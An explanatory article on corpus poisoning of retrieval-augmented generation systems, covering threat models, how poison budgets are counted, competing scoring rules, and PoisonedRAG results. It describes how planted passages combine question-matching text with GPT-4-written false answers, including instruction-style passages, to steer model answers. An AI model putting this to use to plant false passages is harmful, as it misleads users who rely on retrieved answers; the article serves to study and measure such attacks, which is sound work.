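# How many planted passages it takes to change a retrieval-augmented answer

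## How retrieval-augmented answering works and what a poison budget counts

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches passages from a collection of texts and gives them to a language model as context for answering a question. Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). They paired a model that holds facts in its trained parameters with a searchable index of Wikipedia, partly because the facts in a model's parameters cannot easily be revised. An operator can update the facts a RAG system draws on by changing the index, without changing the model.

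Anyone who can add documents to the corpus, the collection that the system searches, can influence its answers, because retrieval makes the corpus part of the model's input, as *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) points out. Researchers call this corpus poisoning or knowledge poisoning. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) sorts attacks on RAG by the point at which the attacker first intervenes, and poisoning comes before retrieval. The false text then stays in place across queries and sessions. Figures for how much false text an attacker needs make sense only if we know how the system selects passages.

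### From question to answer

The system does most of its work before anyone asks a question. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, built the kind of retriever that Lewis and colleagues adopted. They cut the articles in the English Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21,015,324 separate passages of 100 words each. A neural network called the passage encoder turned each passage into a vector, a list of 768 numbers. Training had adjusted this encoder and the one for questions so that a passage's vector lies close to the vectors of questions it can answer. The system computes the passage vectors once and stores them.

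Their paper gives the example question "Who is the bad guy in *The Lord of the Rings*?" A second encoder turns the question into a vector of 768 numbers. The retriever scores each stored vector by its dot product with the question's vector, multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. (In practice, an index finds the highest scores without going through every stored vector.) One Wikipedia passage mentions the actor Sala Baker, best known for playing the villain Sauron. It doesn't contain the words "bad guy", so a keyword search would have trouble finding it, but the encoders can place "bad guy" near "villain", so the passage scores well. The retriever returns the k highest-scoring passages, where k is the retrieval depth. The language model receives the question, those passages and a standing instruction to answer from them, and it should reply "Sauron".

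There is no standard value of k. Karpukhin and colleagues describe 20 to 100 as usual, Lewis and colleagues trained with 5 or 10, and the default is 5 in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), from which most later work on poisoning takes its set-up. The 2020 model by Lewis and colleagues read each passage separately with the question and combined the resulting probabilities. The later systems that Zou and colleagues attacked put all k passages into one context, so the model reads a false passage together with the true ones.

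The retriever scores each passage against the question alone, without comparing passages with one another or checking whether they are true. A passage enters the context if fewer than k others score higher, so the retriever returns k passages even if none is useful. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia, Karpukhin and colleagues found the answer in the top 20 passages for 78.4% of questions. For the other 21.6%, the top 20 would have included no passage with the right answer to contradict a false one. Even before any attack, the default system in *PoisonedRAG* correctly answered 70% of the chosen questions from Natural Questions, 80% from HotpotQA (also built on Wikipedia) and 83% from MS-MARCO (built on web documents).

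### What the attacker can do

A threat model is a list of assumptions about the attacker, and in this field the list has become fairly stable. In Zou and colleagues' version, the attacker picks some target questions and a false target answer for each. For the question above, the target answer might be "Gandalf". The attacker then adds N planted passages per target question to the corpus. The attacker cannot read the existing corpus, query the language model or see its parameters.

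Attacks differ in how much access the attacker has to the retriever. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the retriever's parameters and, in this version, cannot send it queries either. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the parameters and can use them to tune a planted passage to score highly. White-box access is plausible because many systems use public retrievers. Zou and colleagues give the example of ChatRTX, a RAG product from the chip maker NVIDIA, whose default retriever anyone can download.

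The attack assumes that the attacker can write to the corpus. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate, which they call conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. That is more than enough to poison a corpus built from an open encyclopaedia, which takes only a handful of edits. The estimate has little relevance to a company's private files, where Zou and colleagues assume the attacker is an insider.

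Cui and Liu (2026), in *Needle-in-RAG*, summarize the common threat model as an attacker who can write to part of the corpus, cannot control what users ask, and has limited or no access to the retriever and the language model. Their own attacker may also modify existing texts, but most experiments that produce budget figures allow only additions. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Doubt*, for example, add planted passages without changing or removing any clean ones. An attacker who could also rewrite or delete true passages would leave fewer of them to compete with the planted ones, and would probably need a smaller budget than an add-only experiment reports.

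Other assumptions favour the attacker. These attacks target a fixed question, so the attacker knows what the user will ask, usually word for word. Chen and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows the correct answer, as do Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Zhang and colleagues argue that the attacker can learn the system's answer by asking it the question beforehand. That is plausible for a public chatbot, but it seems slightly at odds with their assumption that the attacker cannot query the language model directly.

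### The retrieval condition and the generation condition

Zou and colleagues give two conditions that a planted passage must meet to change an answer. The retrieval condition is that the passage is among the k passages retrieved for the target question. The generation condition is that the model gives the target answer when it reads the passage. They check the generation condition with the planted passage as the only context, reasoning that a passage that leads the model to the target answer on its own is more likely to do so alongside other passages.

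Text that meets one condition can fail the other, and an attack that meets only one rarely succeeds. A passage that merely restates the question will score near the top in retrieval because it closely matches the question, but it contains no answer. Zou and colleagues tested such passages as a baseline on Natural Questions. The retriever returned all of them, but the system gave the target answer for only 3% of questions. Another baseline used text optimised to steer the model but not to be retrieved. The retriever returned none of it, and the success rate was 2%.

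Zou and colleagues call both conditions necessary. The retrieval condition is necessary almost by definition, because at least one planted passage must reach the model to affect the answer, though one may be enough. The generation condition is less clearly necessary when a passage is tested alone. *Prevented is Not Protected* describes a probe in which the planted passage works only in combination with legitimate evidence, so it would fail that test and still change the answer. A passage that passes the test may also fail in a real query, where the model may read four true passages alongside the false one. The requirement is safer as worded in *ToxicRAG* (2026), which allows one planted document per question and says that the system must retrieve relevant poisoned content and the model must then adopt the target claim.

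### Three ways to count a budget

The poison budget is the number of planted passages per question that an attacker needs to reach a stated success rate. Chen and colleagues use the same phrase for a cap on how many passages the attacker may insert for each question. The experimenter chooses that cap, but has to find the number needed by testing several passage counts. A single experiment gives only an upper bound. Zou and colleagues report 97% success with five planted passages, which shows that five are enough in that set-up, but fewer might have done nearly as well.

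"A few passages" can also refer to three quite different quantities:

- The planted-passage count, N, is the number of passages that the attacker adds for one target question.
- The corpus share is N divided by the size of the corpus, planted passages included.
- The poison share is the fraction of the k retrieved passages that are planted. If m planted passages reach the context, the poison share is m/k.

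The Natural Questions corpus in *PoisonedRAG* has 2,681,468 clean passages. Five planted passages are about 0.0002% of that number, but if the retriever returns all five at k = 5, they are 100% of the passages given to the model. With N planted passages and k retrieved, the poison share of the retrieved passages is at most N/k when N is smaller than k, and can reach 100% otherwise. The table shows this limit for a few combinations of N and k.

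| Corpus size | N | k | Corpus share | Highest possible poison share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,681,468 | 5 | 5 | 0.00019% | 100% |
| 2,681,468 | 1 | 5 | 0.00004% | 20% |
| 2,681,468 | 5 | 50 | 0.00019% | 10% |
| 21,015,324 | 5 | 5 | 0.00002% | 100% |

The corpus share in the last row is about an eighth of that in the first, yet the model could receive the same context. The third row has the same corpus share as the first, but at least nine tenths of its context is clean. The corpus share is therefore a poor guide to the strength of an attack. The model receives only k passages, so a report that an attacker needs only 0.0002% of a database doesn't show how much of the context is planted. Corpus size can matter only through retrieval, if a larger collection contains more passages that outscore the planted ones. If planted passages made up 1% of the Natural Questions corpus, there would be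 about 27,000 of them, but at most five could reach the model for a single question at k = 5.

Chen and colleagues rightly treat the cap on planted passages and the retrieval depth, k, as independent parameters, since the attacker controls the first and the operator controls the second. A poison budget is therefore incomplete without a value of k. Five planted passages could make up all of the retrieved passages at k = 5, but at most a tenth of them at k = 50.

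The count is also per question. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reports that the field has converged on scoring question by question against a preset wrong answer. This makes N the natural unit, but the total grows with the number of questions the attacker targets. A hundred questions at five passages each come to 500 planted passages, or roughly 0.02% of the Natural Questions corpus. That share is still tiny, but the attacker has to write much more, and there is more for someone to notice.

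The number of planted passages can also differ from the number of web pages an attacker edits. Zou and colleagues insert short texts that are ready to serve as passages, and the texts for one question total hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words). A system that cuts pages into 100-word blocks might turn one long planted page into several passages, or cut a planted claim in half. Five planted passages could therefore come from edits to five articles or from a single edit to one article.

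### Precision, recall and F1 for planted passages

Experimenters measure the retrieval condition with three scores from search engine research. Precision is the fraction of the k retrieved passages that are planted, m/k, which is the same as the poison share. Recall is the fraction of the N planted passages that the retriever returns, m/N. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) uses F1 averaged over the target questions.

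Higher precision, recall and F1 scores here mean the attack did better. *Towards More Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) gives the example of a question for which four of five planted passages appeared among the top ten. Precision is 4/10, or 0.4, and recall is 4/5, or 0.8. F1 is 2 × 0.4 × 0.8 / 1.2, or about 0.53.

Substituting m/k and m/N into the formula for F1 and simplifying gives

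F1 = 2m / (k + N).

When N equals k, as in the default set-up of *PoisonedRAG*, all three scores equal m/k, so Zou and colleagues report only F1 in their main results. Their black-box F1 of 0.96 on Natural Questions means that, on average, 4.8 of the five retrieved passages were planted.

When N and k differ, F1 cannot reach 1, however good the attack is. With one planted passage, m is at most 1, so F1 is at most 2/(k + 1), which is 0.33 at k = 5. Zhang and colleagues, who plant one passage per question, state this ceiling as 2/(N + 1) because they write N for retrieval depth. On Natural Questions they report an F1 of 0.33 and a recall of 0.98, meaning that the retriever returned the planted passage for 98% of questions. Their F1 is lower than the 0.96 from *PoisonedRAG* because of the ceiling, not because the passage was hard to retrieve. A ceiling also applies to larger sets. With five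 planted passages at k = 50, F1 cannot exceed 10/55, about 0.18, even if the retriever finds all five.

Recall is the better figure for a single planted passage, because it equals the share of target questions that meet the retrieval condition. With several passages per question, average recall is harder to interpret. If N = k = 5, an average recall of 0.96 over 100 questions could mean that 96 questions had all five planted passages in the context and four had none, so the attack could not affect those four. It could also mean that 80 questions had all five and 20 had four, so the attack could affect every question. The share of questions with at least one of their own planted passages in the top k distinguishes these cases. A reported hit rate may not measure exactly this share. The hit rate in *ToxicRAG* counts the retrieval of any injected document, including one made for a different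 question, a limitation that the paper acknowledges.

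## What counts as a successful attack

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of target questions to which the system gives the target answer. For M target questions, Zou and colleagues define it as

ASR = (1/M) × Σ I(answerᵢ = targetᵢ),

where I is 1 if the system's answer to question i matches the target answer and 0 if it doesn't. The difficult part is the equals sign. A language model usually replies in a sentence, which may assert the target answer, reject it, or offer it alongside the right one. Experimenters need a rule for deciding which replies match, and the poison budget depends on that rule.

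### The scoring rules in use

Exact match counts an attack as successful only if the reply is identical to the target answer. Zou and colleagues rejected this rule because it treats "Sam Altman" and "The CEO of OpenAI is Sam Altman" as different answers. They used substring matching, which requires only that the target answer appear somewhere in the reply. Substring matching takes few resources to apply, and anyone can repeat it on the same replies.

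Substring matching produces both false negatives and false positives. It misses replies that express the target answer in other words, so *InceptionRAG* (2026) also accepts a list of paraphrases for each target. It can also match replies that never gave the target answer. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the target "no", which appears inside "I do not know". *Prevented is Not Protected* points out that a reply also counts as a success if it mentions the target only to reject it.

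Chen and colleagues use a stricter version, in which the reply must contain the target answer and must not contain the right one. *PURPOSE* (2026) attributes this rule to Zou and colleagues, but Zou and colleagues' paper requires only that the target appear. *PURPOSE* also describes two ways the strict rule undercounts successful attacks. If the model hedges and gives both answers, the attack counts as a failure. And if the target answer contains the right one, the attack can never count as a success. In the paper's example, the right answer is "midpiece" and the target is a longer phrase that includes that word.

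A human reader can avoid most of these errors, but slowly. Many recent papers instead use a second language model as a judge, and its instructions matter a good deal. Zhang and colleagues tell theirs to decide only whether the reply contains the target answer. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) likewise counts inclusion as success. Such a judge can recognise a paraphrase, but it may still count a reply that rejects the target as a success. Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, asks the judge whether the reply genuinely endorses the target. The judge in *PURPOSE* has a separate label for replies that give both answers, and these count towards the ASR.

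Two further rules use more than one reply to judge an attack. *ToxicRAG* counts an attack as successful only if the reply adopts the target claim and the system's answer before the attack did not already match it. Qian's persistence rate counts only attacks for which the model also endorses the target answer across three rephrasings of the question.

The table scores two invented replies to the earlier question about the bad guy in *The Lord of the Rings*, with "Gandalf" as the target answer. Reply A is "Some sources say Gandalf, but it is Sauron." Reply B is "Older sources say Sauron, but it is Gandalf."

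| Rule | Example of use | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Rejected by Zou and colleagues | Failure | Failure |
| Substring match | Zou and colleagues | Success | Success |
| Target present and right answer absent | Chen and colleagues | Failure | Failure |
| Human reading | Zou and colleagues, as a check | Failure | Success |
| Judge of inclusion | Zhang and colleagues | Probably success | Success |
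| Judge of endorsement | Qian | Failure | Success |
| Endorsement, with a different answer before the attack | *ToxicRAG* | Failure | Success, unless the system already answered "Gandalf" |
| Endorsement that persists | Qian | Failure | Success, if the rephrased questions also yield "Gandalf" |

Substring matching counts reply A as a success even though the system resisted the attack. The strict rule does not count reply B, where the attack plainly worked. Some planted passages acknowledge the old answer and claim that it is out of date, which may well produce replies like B. The strict rule could therefore underrate these passages in particular.

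Substring matching also has a problem when several attackers target the same question with different false answers, because a reply that lists several candidates could count as a success for more than one attacker. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) studies this case and adds a check by GPT-3.5 to its substring rule, but notes that some replies remain ambiguous.

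### How far the rules disagree

Zou and colleagues measured the success of their Natural Questions attacks in two ways, by reading the replies themselves and by substring matching. The table gives both success rates for five answering models, with five planted passages per question.

| Model | Black-box, substring | Black-box, human | White-box, substring | White-box, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
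| PaLM 2 | 97% | 98% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92% | 87% | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-4 | 97% | 92% | 99% | 93% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 97% | 96% | 96% | 92% |
| Vicuna-7B | 88% | 86% | 96% | 88% |

PoisonedRAG concludes that substring matching and human reading give similar success rates. This is fair on average, since the mean difference is about 3 percentage points, but the substring figure is higher in eight of the ten comparisons, once by 8 points. The choice of method can also change how many passages an attack is said to need. If the target success rate is 95%, five black-box passages are enough against GPT-4 under substring matching but too few under human reading.

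The two methods can produce similar totals while disagreeing on individual replies, because false successes and missed ones can cancel out. For PaLM 2 in the white-box setting, the human readers found three more successes than the substring rule did, so the rule must have missed at least three.

One reason to expect a small gap in this experiment is that nearly all the passages the model read were planted. A model is more likely to present two answers, with wording such as "some sources say", when it reads true and false passages together.

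Qian's results fit this expectation. He rebuilt four earlier attacks and compared them with his own on 3,452 Natural Questions queries, with one planted passage per question. The *PoisonedRAG* attack's success rate was 64.3% by substring matching and 48.2% when GPT-4 judged endorsement, a gap of 16.1 points. Across the five attacks, the gap ranged from 11.4 to 16.1 points on Natural Questions and from 9.4 to 14.4 on MS MARCO. The answering model and the corpus also differ from those of Zou and colleagues, so the wider gap can't be attributed to the mixed context alone. Still, substring matching probably overstates success more at small budgets than at large ones.

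Qian warns against comparing his 48.2% directly with the 97% that Zou and colleagues report. Of the 48.8 percentage points between them, about 16 come from the change of scoring rule within his own experiment. The other 33 or so come from using one passage instead of five and other differences in set-up.

The choice of rule can also change which system looks safer. The five attacks rank in the same order under both of Qian's measures, but two of the answering models switch ranks. Against Qian's own attack, GPT-3.5-Turbo has a lower substring rate than Qwen-7B-Chat (59.4% against 61.3%) but a higher judged rate (51.7% against 48.6%). Qian suggests that GPT-3.5-Turbo may more often endorse the target in different words.

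Evaluations of defences are just as sensitive to how success is measured. *Prevented is Not Protected* examined TrustRAG, a defence against poisoning. On HotpotQA, substring matching showed that the target answer disappeared from 20 replies and appeared in 20 others, so the defence appeared to have no net effect. The paper confirmed 16 of the 20 removals as genuine. A judge counted 35 endorsements of the target answer without a defence and 11 with TrustRAG.

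### Whether the judge can be trusted

A judge is a language model and makes mistakes. *ToxicRAG* checked its judge against the majority verdict of three researchers on 300 examples, 100 from each of three datasets. The judge differed from the majority on 15 examples, or 5%. These errors almost cancelled out, as the judge counted 203 successes and the researchers 202. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce (1 is perfect), was between 0.81 and 0.92 on the three datasets. However, the same model wrote the planted passages and judged the replies, and *ToxicRAG* acknowledges that the model and the annotators may share some errors.

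Other checks also support using a model as the judge. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) reports 98% accuracy in a manual review of 150 judgments. Zhang and colleagues checked replies on MS MARCO by hand and found their judge more accurate than substring matching. Qian compared GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus as judges and found that they agreed with a kappa of 0.81. On this evidence, a judge with a clear instruction about endorsement is the better default, though if 5% of its verdicts are wrong, that is still enough to obscure a difference of a few points between two attacks.

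Attack success rates (ASRs) can also cover different sets of questions. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* defines success for cases where the retriever has returned the planted document. If a rate covers only those questions, the reader has to multiply it by the retrieval rate before comparing it with an ASR measured over all questions. For example, if the retriever returns the planted passage for 80% of questions and the attack succeeds on 90% of those, the overall rate is 72%.

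### Rephrased questions

Qian's persistence rate measures how often a successful attack still works when the question is rephrased, since an attacker may not know its exact wording. Of the attacks that his judge counted as successful, 32.3% failed after rephrasing, which lowers his own attack's success rate from 57.5% to about 39%. He examined 200 of these failures by hand. In 43.5% of them the new wording changed what the retriever returned, in 31% the model hedged, and in 24.5% the competing passages outweighed the planted ones.

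Zou and colleagues also tested five paraphrases of each target question, but counted each paraphrase separately. Their black-box attack success rate on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 87%. Counting them separately is an easier standard than requiring the same attack to succeed on several rewordings, but it is arguably more useful for estimating how many users would see the false answer, because each user asks the question in only one way.

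### The answer before the attack

An attack success rate (ASR) doesn't show what the system would have answered without the planted passages. Replacing one wrong answer with another harms accuracy less than replacing a right answer with a false one, though the attacker still controls which false answer the user sees.

The default system in *PoisonedRAG* answered 70 of 100 questions from Natural Questions correctly before the attack, and gave the target answer to 97 of them after it. The attack therefore changed between 67 and 70 right answers, depending on how many of its three failures were on questions the system had originally answered correctly. The other 27 to 30 successes replaced answers that were already wrong or missing.

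If the system was right on c of n questions without an attack, and s attacks succeeded, then the attacks changed at least s + c − n right answers (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of s and c. For the black-box attack on PaLM 2, the range is 79 to 80 on HotpotQA and 74 to 83 on MS MARCO. These bounds assume that a successful attack replaces the right answer, which substring matching doesn't guarantee.

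The range is narrow only because these success rates are so high. With 40 successes and the same 70 right answers, the attack could have changed anywhere from 10 to 40 right answers. Experimenters can show how many changed by reporting each question's result before and after the attack, or by giving a separate ASR for the questions that the system first answered correctly. The *ToxicRAG* rule only partly solves the problem. It excludes cases where the system already gave the target answer, but it doesn't require the earlier answer to be right, so a change from "I don't know" to the target counts as a success.

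Some apparent successes may not be caused by the false claim. In one of Qian's tests, the planted passage was optimised for retrieval but contained no target answer, and the ASR was still 21.3% under his judge. Qian calls this incidental without explaining it further. Zou and colleagues measured an ASR of 1% on Natural Questions for an older attack that also aims only at retrieval, while Qian's version of it scored 38.4% under the judge and 51.2% under substring matching. The model may sometimes reach the target answer on its own, or the judge may be too lenient. Without a baseline from scoring the same questions on a clean corpus, it is hard to know how much of a 48% or 57% success rate is due to the attack.

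The baseline matters most when there are few possible answers. Zou and colleagues also attacked a fact-verification system that outputs one of three labels: supported, refuted, or not enough information. Such a system could easily output the attacker's label by mistake without any attack.

For tests of defences, *InceptionRAG* reports a bypass rate, the share of attacks that still work with a defence switched on, counting only those that worked without it. An attack with an 80% ASR and a 50% bypass rate therefore succeeds on about 40% of the target questions when the defence is on. The bypass rate leaves out any attack that works only with the defence on.

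### Abstention as a third outcome

A RAG system can also decline to answer. Zou and colleagues instruct their model to say that it doesn't know if the retrieved passages don't contain the answer. Under most scoring rules, such a reply counts as a failed attack, just as a correct answer does.

*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* points out that a defence can bring the ASR close to zero by refusing most questions. Some studies report accuracy beside the ASR, which gives indirect evidence of refusals, but none of the papers it reviewed gives the share of refusals. For example, in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the black-box *PoisonedRAG* attack on Natural Questions leaves 27% of answers correct and changes 62% to the target. At least 11% are therefore neither, but these could be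 refusals or other wrong answers. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* gives its judge an existing grading instruction but removes the "not attempted" option, so refusals have no separate category.

Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, ran 432 configurations of a RAG system and separately measured how often it abstained, answered correctly, or gave a manipulated answer. They then used a regression to estimate the effect of each component. With gpt-oss-120b as the answering model instead of Llama 4 Scout, the attack success rate (ASR) was 16.9 percentage points higher, the abstention rate 8.0 points lower and the correct answer rate 8.8 points lower.

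These changes balance, as they should if every reply falls into one of three categories. Almost half of the difference in ASR corresponds to fewer refusals, and the rest to fewer correct answers. From the ASR alone, a reader would infer only that gpt-oss-120b is much easier to fool. It also answers more often in general, which an operator might want for other reasons.

A refusal to answer counts as a successful attack if the attacker only wants to keep users from the right answer, but not if the attacker wants them to believe a particular falsehood.

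### Which questions and which false answers

Zou and colleagues chose closed-ended questions, such as who wrote the *Mission: Impossible* theme and when the iPhone SE came out, because specific factual answers can be scored quantitatively. This is a sensible start, but it leaves out some of the harms that motivate the work. The paper also warns about biased product recommendations, and a question about which product to buy has no single right answer that a substring rule could check for.

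Even the standard datasets don't always fit the description. The MS MARCO examples in *ToxicRAG* include questions about what happens in a wrist sprain and how much a ballet dancer makes. One of its Natural Questions examples is about when the new season of *Gotham* comes out, and the right answer changes with time. For questions like these, a judge has to decide how much of a longer reply must be false for the attack to count as successful. None of the figures above shows how many planted passages an attacker would need to shift the overall slant of such a reply.

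The choice of false answer also matters. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 generate a random answer different from the correct one, and checked each by hand. In *ToxicRAG*, the language model has to propose an incorrect but plausible answer. One of these answers names another actor from the same film, while another defines an Urdu phrase meaning "a puzzle" as "The Whimsy of the Wind". A model may accept the first kind of error more readily. Qian found that attacks on well-established constants, such as the speed of light, tended to fail because the model relied on what it had learned in training. These cases made up about 18% of the failures identified by his judge.

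A fair comparison between attacks therefore needs the same questions and targets. *ToxicRAG* recommends fixing the targets in advance, though it acknowledges that its own runs may have used different questions for different attacks. An ASR also gives every false answer equal weight, so a wrong release date and a wrong medical treatment each count as one success. For this reason, some researchers have proposed measuring severity separately.

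### Sampling error

Zou and colleagues tested 100 questions per dataset, in ten batches of ten different questions. The 97% is therefore 97 successes out of 100, and another sample of questions would probably give a slightly different figure. A Wilson interval estimates the range. If p is the observed rate, n the number of questions and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

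For p = 0.97 and n = 100, the interval runs from about 91.5% to 99%. The simpler textbook formula is a poor choice for rates this high because it would give an upper limit above 100%. The interval assumes the 100 questions are a random sample and covers only the chance variation in which questions were drawn. It doesn't account for scoring errors or for the difference between closed-ended questions and what people really ask.

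Uncertainty in the measured success rate matters most for a poison budget when the rate is near the target. Suppose an experimenter wants the smallest number of passages that gives 90% success, and four passages succeed on 93 of 100 questions. The Wilson interval is about 86% to 97%, so the true rate could be above or below 90%, and 100 questions are too few to tell whether the budget is four or five.

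Small differences between attacks are equally uncertain. *ToxicRAG* reports 88% success on Natural Questions with one of its models, against 83% for the next best attack. The confidence intervals are roughly 80% to 93% and 74% to 89%, and the paper claims no statistical significance. Qian's experiment used 3,452 questions, which reduces the sampling error to less than 2 points either way, but the choice between substring matching and a judge changes his result by far more than that.

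Zou and colleagues applied the substring and human scoring rules to the same replies, so the difference between 97% and 92% for GPT-4 comes from disagreement about what those replies mean. A new sample of questions wouldn't remove this difference, so overlapping intervals are not a reason to dismiss it.

### Retrieval scores and passages planted for other questions

The *ToxicRAG* hit rate counts passages planted for other questions, which is a serious problem in a small corpus. For Natural Questions, the experimenters indexed only 115 to 127 clean passages and added 100 planted ones, one for each question, so 44% to 47% of the corpus was planted. If the retriever had picked five passages at random, at least one would have been planted about 95% of the time. The reported retrieval rate of 100% is therefore very weak evidence that the retriever found the passage meant for the question.

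The paper's other figures are consistent with this. On average, 47% of the five retrieved passages were planted, or about 2.35 per question. At most one of these was meant for the question being asked, so an average of at least 1.35 were meant for other questions. On MS MARCO, where the 100 planted passages were mixed with 9,139 clean ones, the retrieval rate for the same attack was 66%.

This matters much less in a full-sized corpus. Zou and colleagues put 1,000 non-target questions to their Natural Questions system, and the retriever returned planted passages for only 0.3% of them in the black-box setting and 0.9% in the white-box setting. In a corpus of any size, researchers can avoid the problem by labeling each planted passage with its target question and counting only passages whose label matches the question asked, as Chen and colleagues do.

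## Five planted passages against corpora of millions

Most claims that a few passages can change an answer drawn from millions go back to *PoisonedRAG*, which appeared online in 2024 and at USENIX Security in 2025. Zou and colleagues attacked systems that retrieved from 2.68 million clean passages for Natural Questions, 5.23 million for HotpotQA and 8.84 million for MS MARCO. They chose 100 target questions from each dataset, planted five passages per question and set the retriever to return five. With Google's PaLM 2 answering, the black-box attack succeeded on 97% of the targets for Natural Questions, 99% for HotpotQA and 91% for MS MARCO.

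### How the attack builds a passage

Each planted passage has two parts. One part resembles the target question so that the retriever will select the passage. The other gives the language model the target answer, stated as fact in about 30 words of ordinary prose. The black-box attack bases the retrieval part on the question's wording alone, while the white-box attack also tunes it to the retriever.

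GPT-4 wrote the persuasive part. Zou and colleagues checked each text against the generation condition and requested a new version if it failed. This took an average of 1.62 requests per passage for Natural Questions, 1.24 for HotpotQA and 2.69 for MS MARCO. At that rate, the 500 passages for 100 Natural Questions targets need about 810 requests. The white-box adjustment took about 26 more seconds per passage, or just over three and a half hours for all 500 in sequence. An attacker needs few requests and little time to produce the passages, so getting them into the corpus is probably harder.

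The attacker doesn't need an especially capable model to write the passages either. When LLaMA-2-7B, a small open model, wrote the persuasive part, the black-box attack still succeeded on 92% of the Natural Questions targets, 96% for HotpotQA and 79% for MS MARCO. The choice of retriever made little difference. The default was Contriever, a public retriever, and with two alternatives the black-box success rates on the three datasets ranged from 83% to 100%.

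### Results for eight models

The table gives the attack success rates for all eight answering models, in percent and by substring matching.

| Model | Natural Questions, black-box | Natural Questions, white-box | HotpotQA, black-box | HotpotQA, white-box | MS MARCO, black-box | MS MARCO, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 97 | 97 | 99 | 94 | 91 | 90 |
| GPT-3.5 | 92 | 99 | 98 | 99 | 89 | 93 |
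| GPT-4 | 97 | 99 | 93 | 99 | 92 | 91 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 97 | 96 | 98 | 98 | 96 | 92 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 95 | 95 | 98 | 97 | 91 | 74 |
| Vicuna-7B | 88 | 96 | 94 | 91 | 89 | 91 |
| Vicuna-13B | 95 | 96 | 97 | 96 | 92 | 93 |
| Vicuna-33B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 95 | 89 | 90 |

The black-box rates range from 88% to 97% on Natural Questions, from 93% to 99% on HotpotQA and from 89% to 96% on MS MARCO. With 100 questions per dataset, most of the differences between models are too small to rank them. Larger models are not obviously more resistant. On Natural Questions, the rates for the three Vicuna models are 88%, 95% and 91%, from smallest to largest.

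In Zou and colleagues' table, the white-box rate is higher in 11 of the 24 pairs, lower in 10 and equal in 3, which doesn't quite support their statement that the white-box attack does better in most cases. The lowest rate in the table, 74% for LLaMA-2-13B on MS MARCO, is also a white-box result. Zou and colleagues suspect that the adjustment slightly damages a passage's meaning, and that the question's own wording helps to influence both the model and the retriever.

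White-box access also had little room to improve retrieval, because the black-box passages already had a retrieval F1 of 0.96 on Natural Questions, 1.0 on HotpotQA and 0.89 on MS MARCO. The white-box passages scored 1.0, 1.0 and 0.94. At N = k = 5, an attacker without white-box access to the retriever loses almost nothing. That access might matter more with fewer planted passages, or when clean passages rank high enough to take more of the five places.

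The attack also worked on the three-label fact-verification task, with success rates of 97% for the black-box version and 88% for the white-box one.

### Whether a passage needs both parts

To show that both parts matter, Zou and colleagues planted each part separately, again with five passages per question. They also tried passages that tell the model to give the target answer rather than state that answer as fact. Each table cell gives the success rate followed by the retrieval F1.

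| Planted text | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question text alone | 3%, 1.0 | 6%, 1.0 | 2%, 1.0 |
| False text alone | 69%, 0.48 | 100%, 0.99 | 57%, 0.36 |
| Instruction to give the target answer | 62%, 0.73 | 93%, 0.99 | 71%, 0.75 |
| Both parts, black-box | 97%, 0.96 | 99%, 1.0 | 91%, 0.89 |

The question text alone fails because it contains no answer. The false text alone is often not retrieved. On Natural Questions, its F1 of 0.48 means that only about 2.4 of the five planted passages reached the model. Adding the question text doubled that number and raised the success rate from 69% to 97%. On MS MARCO the gain was larger, from 57% to 91%.

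HotpotQA is an exception that the paper's general conclusion leaves out. On that dataset, the false text alone had an F1 of 0.99 and succeeded on all 100 questions, one more than the complete attack, so the retrieval part was unnecessary. One likely reason is that HotpotQA questions combine facts from more than one article. A short text written to answer such a question mentions everything in the question, while each clean passage may cover only half.

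False text alone, with nothing added to help it get retrieved, is ordinary disinformation. If five short false statements about a subject got into the Natural Questions corpus, they would change the answer for about two questions in three, even if their author knew nothing about RAG. The statements would have to address the question directly, as GPT-4's did. A long article that mentions the false claim in passing would probably do worse.

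The ranking of the attacks is less certain than the case for two parts. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a white-box version of the instruction attack succeeded on 97% of the Natural Questions targets, compared with 64% for the white-box attack from *PoisonedRAG*. This ranking may not last either, because models differ in how readily they follow instructions in retrieved documents, and developers have worked on that weakness.

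### What the default setting measures

In the black-box Natural Questions experiment, an average of 4.8 of the five passages retrieved for each question were planted. Over 100 questions, the model received roughly 480 planted passages and 20 clean ones. Even if each clean passage went to a different question, about 80 questions had none.

On HotpotQA, the F1 rounds to 1.0, so hardly any question had a clean passage. On MS MARCO, the F1 is 0.89, so about 55 of the 500 passages were clean. That is the most in any of the three experiments, and seven of the eight models have their lowest black-box rate on MS MARCO. Some of the clean passages may not have helped, since a passage can be on the right subject without containing the answer.

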